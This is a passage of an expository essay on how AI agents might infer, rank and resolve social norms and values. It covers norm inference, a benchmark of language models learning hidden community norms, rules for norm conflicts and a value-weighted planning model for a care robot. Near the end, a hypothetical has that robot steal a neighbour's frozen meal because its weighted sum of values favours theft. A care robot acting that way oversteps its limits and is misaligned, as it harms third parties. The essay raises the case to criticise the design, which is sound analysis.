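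Arnold and colleagues keep rewards in their hybrid design. The agent first narrows its options to those that best satisfy its norms, then maximises reward among them. In a three-by-three grid, for example, an agent with a norm against entering one corner learns to go to a permitted goal, even though the forbidden one is easier to reach. Because norms only limit the agent's options, it still needs some other way to choose among those that remain.

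### The 2018 experiment

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests the timing problem on a task about consent. A care robot should give care if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot observes any signal at the current step and whether it has just given care, but has no record of earlier signals.

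In each of 500 trials, a demonstrator that knew the norm produced 30 runs of 30 steps. An IRL program inferred a reward function from these runs and then acted on it for another 30 runs. In every trial it gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted on 30% to 70% of the steps, while choosing at random would be wrong on about half.

Adding the patient's current wishes to the state would have solved the problem, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers will not generally know in advance which parts of the past matter. Knowing that is almost the same as knowing the norm. Their method, norm inference, searches for a temporal logic formula that fits the behaviour, favouring short formulas that the demonstrator satisfies much better than random behaviour would. Once it has a candidate formula, it adds to the state exactly the memory that the formula requires.

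However, they did not run norm inference on the consent task, and they expect that finding such a complex norm would take a long time. The experiment shows that this kind of IRL fails at the task, but not that norm inference succeeds.

Kasenberg and colleagues ran norm inference on a demonstrator that pursued rewards and followed no norm. The demonstrator moved around a four-by-four grid with a random reward in each cell, and each move had a 20% chance of going in the wrong direction. In each of 50 trials, the program inferred norms from 30 runs of 30 steps, and an agent then acted on those norms. In many cases the agent earned about as much as the demonstrator. They plot the individual results but report no average or success rate.

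The researchers present the two tests as a wager. A learner that looks for norms can do reasonably well even if there are none, while a learner that looks for rewards fails badly if there is a norm with a complicated time structure. The tests only partly support this, because the wager also depends on norm inference working when a complex norm exists. Both tasks were tiny, and the researchers gave the program the relevant concepts, such as "consent given". They also concede that a neural network with memory could in principle overcome the timing problem, although it would be harder for people to interpret. Current language models can use a record of earlier events, so the proof about timing does not rule out their learning such norms.

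### Written and unwritten norms

One test suggests that current language models still find norms hard to infer, even with that record. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models as newcomers in simulated communities, such as a café or a clothing shop. Each community had a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm from others' behaviour and from public sanctions on violators, and then had to complete new tasks without a single violation.

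GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of the tests when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when the researchers gave it the norm. Claude Opus 5 inferred norms best, with a success rate of 55.3%. The best human results averaged 88.0%, so people can solve the tasks, but this figure doesn't measure how well an average person does. The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups, and it kept this rule while others made 173 moves that broke it without penalty.

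This is good evidence for writing norms down, since a model that has a norm in words usually follows it, at least in a simple grid world, without being given any values first. But it gives less support to the idea that agents can do what people do in their roles, because people pick up many of a role's norms without instruction. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* reports that when people listed the norms for everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% were specific to the scene. Explicit instructions are rare, and watching others reveals few prohibitions, because people who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could notice.

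Copying other agents is not a solution either. *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language-model agents copied a community's unnecessary behaviour even when this brought explicit penalties, and that they needed an explicit framework for normative reasoning to acquire the community's norms. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in one of the tests by Li and colleagues, where it never mistook a pointless habit shared by all the other agents for the norm. However, that test covered only eight norms that it had already mastered.

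### Gaps between the norms

Even a complete set of written norms needs interpretation. Arnold and Scheutz, in later work on robots, call the unstated criteria for following a norm its "spirit". They mention a bartender who has to bring a child into a rowdy bar briefly. Customers might well moderate their language, even though nobody has posted a new rule.

In a later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (Edelman et al., 2025) argue that plain text gives an AI system no reliable basis for applying a norm to new cases. If a developer tells a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, then giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts could each count as helpful. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of both values and norms, which would record what a norm is for and how it relates to other norms. They acknowledge that such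 models are still mostly theoretical.

Chopra and Singh also reject maxims as broad as "be helpful," so criticizing that maxim does not count against their position. A norm such as "do not use a phone while driving" leaves much less to interpret. A norm this precise is easy to check, but it may not cover unforeseen cases. A broad norm does cover them, though the agent has to work out how to apply it.

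Norms can leave gaps, as in the case of the car that listens to its passengers. The privacy norm in Chopra and Singh's system restricts what the manufacturer may share with third parties, but not how the manufacturer may use the conversations, so an agent that knew only the norms would have no reason to object to that use.

Human norms could also have gaps when an AI system is more capable than people. People are generally allowed to say whatever others find interesting, and this does little harm because no human speaker is irresistible. A much more persuasive AI system could follow the same norm and do a great deal of harm.

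### Who does the value work

Chopra and Singh address the problem of the listening car through governance. Their fullest example is a lender whose algorithm does not use race but rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account, finds no violation or negligence, and clears it. The regulator can then propose a stricter norm against discrimination and require lenders to report outcomes every quarter. Stakeholders could close the gap in the car's privacy norm in the same way.

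To do so, they have to notice that an outcome conflicts with a value. Chopra and Singh accordingly define a system as ethical at a given time, from the point of view of certain values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values. The definition does not mention norms. Norms serve as the agents' ethics, but values remain the standard for judging the system as a whole.

On this argument, the agent can therefore leave knowledge of values to the people who write and revise its norms, and even they do not need a full model of human values. The regulator only had to recognise that this pattern of rejections was unfair. It did not need a complete list of values, or a number for how far each loan promotes fairness. People can often agree that a pattern is unfair while disagreeing about how fairness ranks against economic growth.

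However, the correction comes late, since the lender had already turned the applicants away and the passengers would already have lost their privacy. Governance also depends on who takes part. Chopra and Singh's definition is relative to a chosen set of values, so two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. They note that norms on slavery, among other matters, have changed over the last two centuries. An agent that followed the norms of a slaveholding society would have complied with that system's ethics "for all practical purposes".

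Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, largely agree with Arnold and colleagues that a system should represent its principles explicitly, but they deny that observation can supply the principles. The fact that people follow a norm does not imply that anyone ought to. They would take the principles from ethical theory and use observation only for the facts needed to apply them. That brings back the disputes between theories that the appeal to norms was supposed to avoid.

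Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify norms by appeal to fair agreement. Where people have not actually agreed, an AI system could follow the norms they would agree to. But whoever works out what those norms are, whether the agent or someone else, needs to know a good deal about what the people concerned want and value.

Norms also have to keep up with change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that common training methods capture people's preferences at the time developers collect the data, and the model does not update them automatically in use. Stakeholders can revise an explicit norm much more easily, but the agent must be able to adopt the new version. Winikoff and colleagues' train agent cannot yet do this while running.

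An agent could also help find the gaps without knowing any values. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests that an agent compare a new goal with its duties in the current context, and ask for clarification if the goal matches none of them. Recording conversations for advertisers is not one of a car's ordinary duties, so the car would ask first. Whether this protects the passengers depends on whether the car asks them or the manufacturer.

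## Can norms alone settle conflicts between priorities?

An agent can ask for clarification when none of its norms covers a situation, but it has a different problem when several norms apply and it cannot comply with all of them. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another.

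*Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a location-sharing app for families. Mary is eight and is going to the park alone for the first time, so her father, Paul, asks her to share her location with him when she is there. He also has a meeting and does not want messages during it, so he asks her not to share her location between 3 and 5 p.m. If Mary accepts both requests, the app treats each agreement as a norm. If she then arrives at the park at 4 p.m., one norm requires her to share her location and the other forbids it.

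Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of dilemma, and Mary's app could face all of them:

- Two norms conflict with each other. At 4 p.m. one agreement requires the app to share Mary's location and the other forbids it.
- A norm conflicts with the user's own priorities. Only the park agreement applies, but Mary cares more about her independence than about the safety that the agreement provides.
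- Two people rank the same concerns differently. No agreement covers the walk home. Paul puts safety above privacy and Mary puts privacy above safety.

Researchers have developed several ways to resolve conflicts between two norms without reasoning about values.

### Rules for choosing between two norms

Most of the methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed give one norm priority over the other. Three classic rules determine which:

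- The later norm wins (*lex posterior*). If Paul made the request about his meeting last, the app does not share the location. If he made it first, the app shares. Kayal and colleagues' own app used this rule.
- The norm from the higher authority wins (*lex superior*). This gives no answer here, because both requests came from Paul.
- The more specific norm wins (*lex specialis*). This gives no answer either. One agreement limits the place and the other limits the time, so neither is a special case of the other.

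Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, argue that specificity is a "red herring". Their calculus works out what a person currently wants from a series of statements, using two principles:

```
If doing A always involves doing B:
   A is obligatory  ->  B is obligatory
   B is forbidden   ->  A is forbidden
```

If someone tells you that you must cook on Monday and that you cannot cook vegetables in the morning, you can comply with both norms by cooking something else, so the more specific one does not override the other. The statements "do not cook vegetables" and "you must help cook vegetables" do conflict. If the ban comes first, the later obligation makes an exception to it, but if the ban comes last, it cancels the obligation. The order of the statements therefore decides which norm applies, regardless of which is more specific.

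In Mary's case the calculus gives the same result as the later-norm rule, and it would do so even if more were at stake. If Paul had once asked Mary to share her location from a hospital, his later request about the meeting would also cancel that request between 3 and 5 p.m. Olson and colleagues designed the calculus for the changing wishes of one person or institution and leave merging several people's norms to future work.

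People can avoid such results by writing priorities and exceptions in advance. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses medication. Respect for the user's autonomy supports accepting the refusal, while preventing harm supports giving the medication, especially if it is critical, like insulin. Stakeholders, such as ethicists, domain experts and members of the public, decide what the robot should do and write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". For example, when the user refuses a non-critical medication, the robot does not give it, unless the user has refused a set number of times, in which case the robot reports the refusals to a human supervisor. Rules can also have priorities, so that a stronger rule defeats a weaker one. A rule for Mary's app might be "when Mary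 is at the park, share her location with Paul, unless he is in a meeting".

Townsend and colleagues state that people make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They also acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. Even a ranking as natural as putting harm prevention above respect for autonomy can fail when the harm is negligible and the infringement of autonomy is grave.

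Another approach is to narrow the norms until they no longer overlap. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, describe software agents that place a sensor on a grid. One norm obliges them to place it where *x* is between 10 and 50 and *y* is between 5 and 45. Another forbids placing it where *x* is between 5 and 60 and *y* is between 15 and 40. The program finds the overlap and removes it from the prohibition, which then covers only the strips where *x* is below 10 or above 50.

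The program could equally have removed the overlap from the obligation. Similarly, Mary's app could change the park agreement to "share at the park, except between 3 and 5 p.m.", or the other agreement to "do not share between 3 and 5 p.m., except at the park". Either change removes the conflict, but they have opposite results at the park at 4 p.m. The procedure finds the exact extent of the conflict but doesn't determine which norm to narrow, so Kollingbaum and colleagues add a separate policy for that.

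### Learning which norm matters more

An agent could instead learn the importance of its norms by observing how someone behaves when they conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, present a method for this. It builds on their earlier work, in which a designer gives each norm a weight and the agent minimises a total cost:

```
total cost = w1 × V1 + w2 × V2 + ... + wn × Vn
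```

Here *w1* is the weight of the first norm and *V1* measures how much the agent violates it. To calculate *V1*, the program finds the fewest time steps it would have to ignore for the agent's behaviour to comply with the norm, counting later steps less. If Mary spends from 4 to 5 p.m. at the park, the app has to violate one of the agreements for an hour, so it violates the one with the lower weight.

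The method in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) also works when the results of actions are uncertain, while many other methods assume that the results are known in advance. Kasenberg therefore defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has no chance of obeying all its norms.

The inverse method infers weights from behaviour. The program starts with a list of norms and a record of someone's actions. It tries a set of weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would tend to act, and compares this with the record. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats these steps until the weights stabilise.

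Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms: always be in the "good" cell at the top left, and never be in the "bad" cell between the starting cell and the good one. Each move succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers chose four pairs of weights that led to different behaviour and recorded ten runs of ten steps for each. They also gave the learner two false norms, the opposites of the real ones.

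| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights | Weight on false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| ignores the good cell and avoids the bad one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

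In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last case, the learner gave some weight to the false norm "avoid the good cell" and chose wrongly in some positions.

The first row shows a limit of learning from behaviour. The demonstrator gave the norms equal weight, but the learner concluded that one mattered twice as much as the other. Both sets of weights produce the same route on this grid, so the learner could not tell from the recorded behaviour which set the demonstrator used. The two sets might lead to different choices elsewhere. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights.

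The method also needs people to supply the possible norms, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, later described this line of work as feasible only in small domains. They still see an advantage in explicit norms, because an agent can point to a conflict between norms when it explains its choice. An agent that has learned only a reward function cannot represent that conflict.

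The cost formula is a rough measure of moral importance. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the badness of violating a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. Drawing on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, Townsend and colleagues raise a more general problem with adding weights: the moral importance of two factors together may not equal the sum of their separate contributions.

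All these methods use information that the two norms themselves do not contain:

| Method | Outside information | When it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later norm wins | when each norm was issued | both date from the same moment |
| Higher authority wins | a ranking of those who issue norms | the same person, or people of equal rank, issued both |
| More specific norm wins | which actions and situations include others | the norms overlap but neither contains the other |
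| Written priorities and exceptions | the judgement of stakeholders | nobody foresaw the case, or the rules rank equally |
| Narrowing | a policy on which norm to narrow | the policy does not cover the pair |
| Learned weights | the behaviour of someone who faced such conflicts | the record contains no relevant conflict, or the weights are equal |

The rule that the later norm prevails is easy to apply because dates are morally neutral, but for the same reason it doesn't account for what is at stake. Stakeholders' judgements and demonstrations are more sensitive to the stakes because they reflect somebody's priorities.

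### Several people with different values

Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that ethical agents need to reason directly about those priorities, and about more than one person's. They hold that ethics always involves one party's concern for another and some notion of justice. An agent acts for its user but also affects other people, so it should represent the value preferences of its user and everyone else concerned, as well as the norms of the system. Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, similarly describe technology that supports one person as subject to the norms of the people around them.

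An agent that controls a phone's ringer may let any call from a relative ring loudly if it always puts safety above privacy. A user who attends many meetings will then often break meeting norms and attract sanctions. A fixed ranking of the two values does not solve this, because people's priorities change with the context. For example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, prefers safety to privacy when travelling, so his agent takes pictures of his surroundings and shares them with friends. When he travels with Dave, a trusted friend, he does not need to give up privacy in this way.

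The objection is strongest when there are not two norms to compare. If only the park agreement applies, a system of norms can require Mary's app to comply, but it does not represent her reason for objecting. No norm applies on the walk home. The family could add one, such as "a parent decides for a child under ten". The app could then follow it without weighing anyone's values, but whoever wrote the norm would already have decided whose priorities count.

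Knowing everyone's values does not settle these conflicts either. Suppose that sharing Mary's exact location is worth 9 to Paul and 2 to Mary, while sharing only that she is on her way is worth 5 to each. The first option has the higher total, 11 against 10, but the second treats them equally. Murukannaiah and colleagues call the choice between standards such as highest total and equal treatment an "ethical posture", and they want the system and each agent to have one. The example is simplified, since they do not think that value preferences can in general be treated as utilities.

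Values also conflict within one person. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who cares about both frugality and quality. A flimsy table costs $100 and a sturdy one $200, so each choice serves one value and goes against the other. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it serves both. Other pairs, such as support for a free market and support for a regulated economy, always conflict. An agent that reasons about values therefore still needs a way to resolve conflicts between them.

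Murukannaiah and colleagues set out a research agenda and did not test an agent with access to people's values. Their argument shows what norms leave unsettled, but not that such an agent would make better choices.

### Predicting people's choices from their values

Kayal and colleagues did test whether values help to resolve norm conflicts. Their model uses five values and represents a person's priorities as five numbers that add up to 1. It represents each agreement in the same way, according to how far it promotes each value. For each value, the model then compares the two agreements' distances from the user's own number:

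```
prediction = |agreement 2 − user| − |agreement 1 − user|
```

A positive result favours agreement 1. Their numerical example works out as follows:

| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agreement 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agreement 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

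(Kayal and colleagues print 0.2 for safety, but their formula gives 0.1.) Safety is this user's most important value, and agreement 2 promotes it most. Yet the model counts safety in favour of agreement 1, because 0.2 is closer to 0.3 than 0.5 is. The model therefore measures how closely an agreement matches the user's priorities, not how much it promotes them.

The researchers recruited 400 adults online and excluded four who broke the quality-control rules, leaving 396. Each participant played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. Participants first divided a pie chart among the five values to show their general priorities. They then read eight scenarios, wrote a location-sharing request for each, and used another pie chart to show which values the request supported. The scenarios came in pairs, including the one about Mary's park and Paul's meeting. In the 1,067 cases where a pair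 of requests conflicted, participants indicated on a slider which they preferred.

Participants preferred the later request in 65.5% of conflicts, and the request to share or receive a location over the request not to in 62.9%. The researchers then fitted statistical models to the choices, allowing for differences between participants:

| Information in the model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
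| order of the requests | 68.4% |
| order and values | 75.1% |
| order and norm type (obligation or prohibition) | 77.6% |
| order, norm type and values | 77.9% |

Values clearly helped when the model had only the order of the requests. Once it also had the norm type, adding values improved its fit by only 0.3 percentage points, though the improvement was statistically significant. An app could therefore predict people's preferences nearly as well without their values, using only the order of the requests and the norm type. But if the meeting request came last in Mary's 4 p.m. conflict, the order would favor the meeting, while the norm type would favor the park request, which is the obligation.

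This result supports the case for norms only in a narrow setting. The same person made both requests, so the later one may simply reflect a change of mind. If Mary's mother had made one of them, the app could infer much less from its date about which should take priority. Kayal and colleagues chose the simpler setting deliberately and suggest studying conflicts between people next. The participants were adults imagining family life, and the later request always appeared on the right of the slider. The researchers also report no test of the models on conflicts outside the data used to fit them. Above all, the study measured what people preferred, which may not be what was morally right.

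Participants largely agreed about which values each request supported, and the average of their judgements predicted choices at least as well as each person's own judgements did. An app might therefore ask users only for their general priorities. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) proposes going further and having the agent predict which values a situation promotes. The agent could then explain, for example, that it shared a location because the occasion was sociable and the user values social recognition.

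### The spirit of a norm

An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between two norms by considering what they are for. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. They think an agent needs to combine common-sense inference with learning from data to capture that spirit.

Paul asked Mary not to share her location during his meeting because he did not want interruptions. The app could send her location silently, so he could check it if he was worried. This would break the wording of the meeting agreement but serve the purpose of both agreements. None of the methods in the table of resolution rules would produce this solution, because they only choose between the norms or change where and when each applies.

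However, the agreement's wording does not reveal its purpose. Kayal and colleagues also describe an agreement with the same terms, not to share a location between 3 and 5 p.m., that serves a child's privacy and independence. Silent sharing would defeat that purpose. To tell the two cases apart, the app needs the family's reason for making the agreement, which is information about values but far less than a full model of them.

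### Blaming the system

Defenders of norms can reply that a good system would not put its agents in such a position. Chopra and Singh discuss Jean Valjean from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting the family starve when he could prevent it. Chopra and Singh blame the French society of the novel for leaving Valjean without an acceptable option, and do not pass judgement on him.

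This is sensible advice for designers. When Paul makes his second request, an app could check for conflicts and ask him which agreement should apply if Mary is at the park during the meeting. Santos and colleagues describe several methods for detecting such conflicts before a system runs. But an agreement about a place can overlap with almost any agreement about a time, so a busy family might have to answer many questions, most of them about situations that never arise.

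The reply also leaves the agent's own decision open. Valjean has to decide whether to take the bread while his society is still unjust, and Mary's app has to do something at 4 p.m. even if Paul should have given clearer instructions. Under Chopra and Singh's approach, the agent can account for its choice afterwards and people can improve the norms, but the approach doesn't specify which norm the agent should break in the meantime.

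### Are priorities among norms a value ordering?

A more direct reply is that the agent needs only a priority among its norms. If Paul ranks the park agreement above the meeting agreement, the app can share Mary's location without any concept of safety or privacy. Whether this avoids relying on values depends on where the priority comes from. A rule that the later norm takes precedence does not rank values. But if Paul ranks the park agreement first because he cares more about Mary's safety than about a quiet meeting, he has applied his own ranking of values and given the app the result.

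Even then, the priority between the norms is distinct from the ordering of values. Mary may accept the priority even though she generally puts privacy above safety, perhaps because she is nervous about her first trip alone. People who rank values differently can therefore agree on a priority between two norms. This is an advantage because the app does not have to decide whose values are correct.

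A priority between norms also contains less information than the values behind it. Suppose Mary's school forbids pupils to use their phones on trips, and a trip goes to the park. Paul's ranking of the two earlier agreements does not determine where the new norm belongs, so someone has to decide. An agent that knew the family's value ordering, and how far each norm promotes each value, could work out the new norm's place itself.

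Charlie's case makes a simple priority harder to maintain. If sharing pictures takes priority over privacy except when Dave is there, the priority already has one condition, and other companions and places may require more. Each condition depends on a judgement about how much safety and privacy matter in that situation. A long enough list of conditions could reproduce all the choices Charlie's values would lead to, but it would not contain his reasons. Such a list may be practical for a father and daughter with a dozen agreements, but an agent that regularly meets new people with new norms will keep finding pairs of norms that nobody has ranked.

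## How does a BDI agent choose plans by values?

An agent would not need a ranking for every pair of norms if it could compare its options directly by the values at stake. Cranefield and colleagues worked out how a BDI agent could do this, using the example of the care robot choosing a meal for its user. Their agent picks the plans that best serve its user's values, given how well the user is already doing on each.

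### Values as needs

The model treats a value somewhat like a need that grows when neglected. Each value *v* has a target, T(*v*), and a current state, S(*v*), which measures on the same scale how satisfied the value is. The state decays over time unless the agent acts to promote the value. For example, someone who has gone a long time without coffee has a low state for hedonism, so pleasure becomes more urgent. Cranefield and colleagues let the programmer set the rate of decay and keep the targets constant for the agent's whole life.

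The programmer also gives each value a salience for each goal, sal(*v*, *g*), which is the weight of value *v* when the agent pursues goal *g*. Health might have a high salience for choosing a meal and a low one for choosing a television programme. Salience and the gap between target and state together determine how important the value is at the moment:

```
importance of v = sal(v, g) × (max(T(v) − S(v), 0))²
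```

A value at or above its target has an importance of zero, however salient it is. Below the target, importance grows with the square of the gap, though programmers can substitute another function. With the square, a gap of 20 counts four times as much as a gap of 10. A dieter whose health is close to its target, and who has had little enjoyment lately, can therefore eat birthday cake without any change in the salience of health.

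To choose, the agent works out what each course of action would do to the states and takes the one that leaves the smallest total:

```
minimise   Σ sal(v, g) × (max(T(v) − S(v), 0))²     (summed over all values v)
```

Cranefield and colleagues add the rule that values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle should not both be important. The formula does not enforce this rule, so designers have to follow it when they choose the numbers.

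### The effects of four meals

The care robot works with four values: desire (giving users what they want), health, wealth and sustainability. Its plan for feeding the user has three sub-goals, which are to choose a meal, prepare it and have the user eat it. The programmer annotates the plans under each sub-goal with their effects on the four values:

| Meal | Choosing | Preparing | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
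| Frozen meal | desire +10 | wealth −7, sustainability +15 | health +10 |
| Toast | desire +5 | wealth −1, sustainability +20 | health −10 |
| Local pizza | desire +20 | on foot: wealth −20, health +4, sustainability +10; by car: wealth −20, sustainability +7 | health −5 |
| Cheap pizza | desire +20 | wealth −10, sustainability −5 | health −5 |

The cheap pizza comes from a multinational company, which Cranefield and colleagues call "evil". The agent can walk to the local pizzeria only in good weather, which has a probability of 50%. It therefore averages the effects of walking and driving, and expects the local pizza to lower health by 3 and raise sustainability by 8.5.

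### From the tree to a running program

The agent's choices of plan for different sub-goals depend on one another, so it cannot pick the best-looking plan for each sub-goal separately. A robot that has chosen the frozen meal for its effect on desire must not then prepare toast because toast is cheaper. Cranefield and colleagues therefore turn the goal-plan tree into a constraint problem, a set of conditions that a solution must satisfy all at once. The procedure has four steps.

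1. The programmer marks a goal, such as feeding the user, as one that the agent should pursue by value-based reasoning.
2. Before the program runs, a preprocessor collects every plan that could contribute to the goal and writes the constraints. Each goal must have exactly one chosen plan. The effects of a plan are the sum of the effects of its steps, and the effects of a goal are those of its chosen plan. Further constraints preserve the plans' context conditions and keep the choices consistent with one another.
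3. When the agent reaches the goal, it sends the problem to an external constraint solver. The solver finds the choices that minimise the formula and returns the number of the chosen plan for each goal in the tree.
4. The agent pursues the goal with this list of choices attached, and passes the list down to every sub-goal.

The list steers the agent because the preprocessor has also added a test to every plan's context condition:

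```
Before:  to achieve g, if c:   do P
After:   to achieve g, if c and (there is no list, or the list
         gives this plan's number for g):   do P
```

At each branch, the ordinary reasoning cycle now finds only one applicable plan and takes it. Jason, the BDI language used here, needs no modification. But the agent cannot change its plans while running, because the preprocessor has already built the constraints from them. If a chosen plan fails, the programmer's recovery plan must also restart the goal without the list, or the agent would have to repeat the failed choice.

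For the meal, the solver handled 194 variables and 370 constraints in about a quarter of a second. Cranefield and colleagues did not test larger problems.

### The printed numbers and the printed choice

The paper's main example gives all four values equal salience and a target of 100. Desire stands at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The frozen meal would raise health to 60, which is 40 short of the target, so health contributes 40² = 1,600 to its total. The same calculation for every value and meal, with a salience of 1, gives these results:

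| Option | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 0 | 1,600 | 729 | 4,225 | **6,554** |
| Toast | 0 | 3,600 | 441 | 3,600 | **7,641** |
| No change | 0 | 2,500 | 400 | 6,400 | **9,300** |
| Local pizza | 0 | 2,809 | 1,600 | 5,112 | **9,521** |
| Cheap pizza | 0 | 3,025 | 900 | 7,225 | **11,150** |

The lowest total is the best, so by the printed numbers the robot should serve the frozen meal. But Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, which by the formula is even worse than leaving all four values as they are.

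No set of salience weights can make either pizza the best choice, although all the meals tie if only desire has any weight. Pizza's only advantage is that the user wants it more, but desire is already above its target, so the extra desire does not count. The frozen meal does better than both pizzas on each of the other three values.

The state numbers may be in the wrong order. Of the 24 ways to assign 110, 50, 80 and 20 to the four values, only one makes the local pizza best: desire 20, health 80, wealth 110 and sustainability 50. The local pizza then scores 5,951 and the frozen meal 6,225. But the mistake could equally be in the effects or the code.

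Cranefield and colleagues also report that the agent chooses the cheap pizza when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter, because the pizza saves money. This second result is also odd, since the cheap pizza saves money only compared with the local pizza. It costs 3 more than the frozen meal and is worse for health, so giving wealth more weight counts against it. Only a strong unmet desire could put it first. Their other two results fit the effects in the tree. The agent chooses the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else.

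The formula and the constraints work as described, so the example doesn't refute the method, but it does show how hard such a model is to check by eye. Local pizza sounds like a sensible compromise between pleasure, health and the environment, so a user who received one would have no reason to suspect that the robot had miscalculated.

### How exactly must the agent know the weights?

Since pizza cannot win in the printed state, the weights matter only for the choice between the frozen meal and toast. Writing *h*, *w* and *s* for the weights of health, wealth and sustainability, toast has the lower total when

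```
2000h < 288w + 625s
```

With equal weights, the left side is more than twice the right. If one weight changes and the others stay equal, the agent chooses toast over the frozen meal only when sustainability weighs more than about 2.7 times as much as each of the others, wealth more than 4.8 times as much, or health less than 0.46 times as much. A designer who knew only that the user cares about these things roughly equally would therefore get the right meal. The effects do not have to be exact either, since the agent would still choose the frozen meal if eating it lowered health by 1 instead of raising it by 10.

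This tolerance shrinks as the states change. Suppose the robot goes on choosing meals, nothing decays and the user receives no income. With equal weights, the next choices run as follows:

| Meal | Health, wealth, sustainability beforehand | Frozen meal | Toast | Toast wins if wealth weighs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 80, 20 | 6,554 | 7,641 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 60, 73, 35 | 4,556 | 5,309 | 3.0 |
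| 3 | 70, 66, 50 | 3,306 | 3,725 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 80, 59, 65 | 2,804 | 2,889 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 90, 52, 80 | 3,050 | 2,801 | 0.6 |

After four frozen meals, the user's health is high enough and their wealth low enough that the robot switches to toast. Cranefield and colleagues wanted this kind of balancing over time, which a fixed ranking of health above wealth would not produce. But if the designer had underestimated the weight of wealth by a fifth, the robot's choice at the fourth meal would differ from the one the user's values support.

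Such an error does little damage as measured by the formula, because the weights need to be exact only when two options are nearly equal in value. For meals, rough weights are probably good enough, whether a designer guesses them or an agent learns them from the user's behaviour. This counts against the idea that value-based reasoning requires a full model of human values, but only if the list of values includes everything that matters to the choice.

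### A weighted sum forbids nothing

Suppose a neighbour's freezer holds an identical frozen meal that the robot can take. Stealing it has the same effects as buying one, except that the user saves the 7 points of wealth. In the printed state, the stolen meal scores 6,225 against 6,554 for the bought one, and none of the four values concerns the neighbour, so the robot steals the meal.

The designer could add honesty as a fifth value, with the same salience and with both its target and its state at 100. If theft lowers honesty by 19, the stolen meal scores 6,586 and the robot buys one. If theft lowers honesty by 18, the stolen meal scores 6,549 and the robot steals. The robot weighs the loss of honesty against its effects on the other values, so the loss needed to deter theft depends on the user's circumstances. If the user's wealth were 20 instead of 80, the same small saving would matter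 more, and the robot would steal even if theft lowered honesty by 34.

Ignoring any surplus above the target makes this worse. If good deeds had raised honesty to 120, a theft that lowered it by 20 would carry no penalty, because honesty would still meet its target. Satiation suits pleasure or money, where someone who has plenty needs no more for now, but it makes little sense for honesty, because being honest for a month doesn't give anyone the right to steal.

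A large enough penalty would prevent theft in every situation the designer thought to test, but a guarantee has to come from outside the weighted sum. The solver for the constraint problem must respect every plan's context condition, so a designer could give the plan for taking the neighbour's meal a condition that is never true, which amounts to regimentation. The robot then could not steal even to keep its user from starving. A weighted sum would allow that theft, as many people would, but it would also allow theft to save the price of a frozen dinner.

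### Valuings in place of totals

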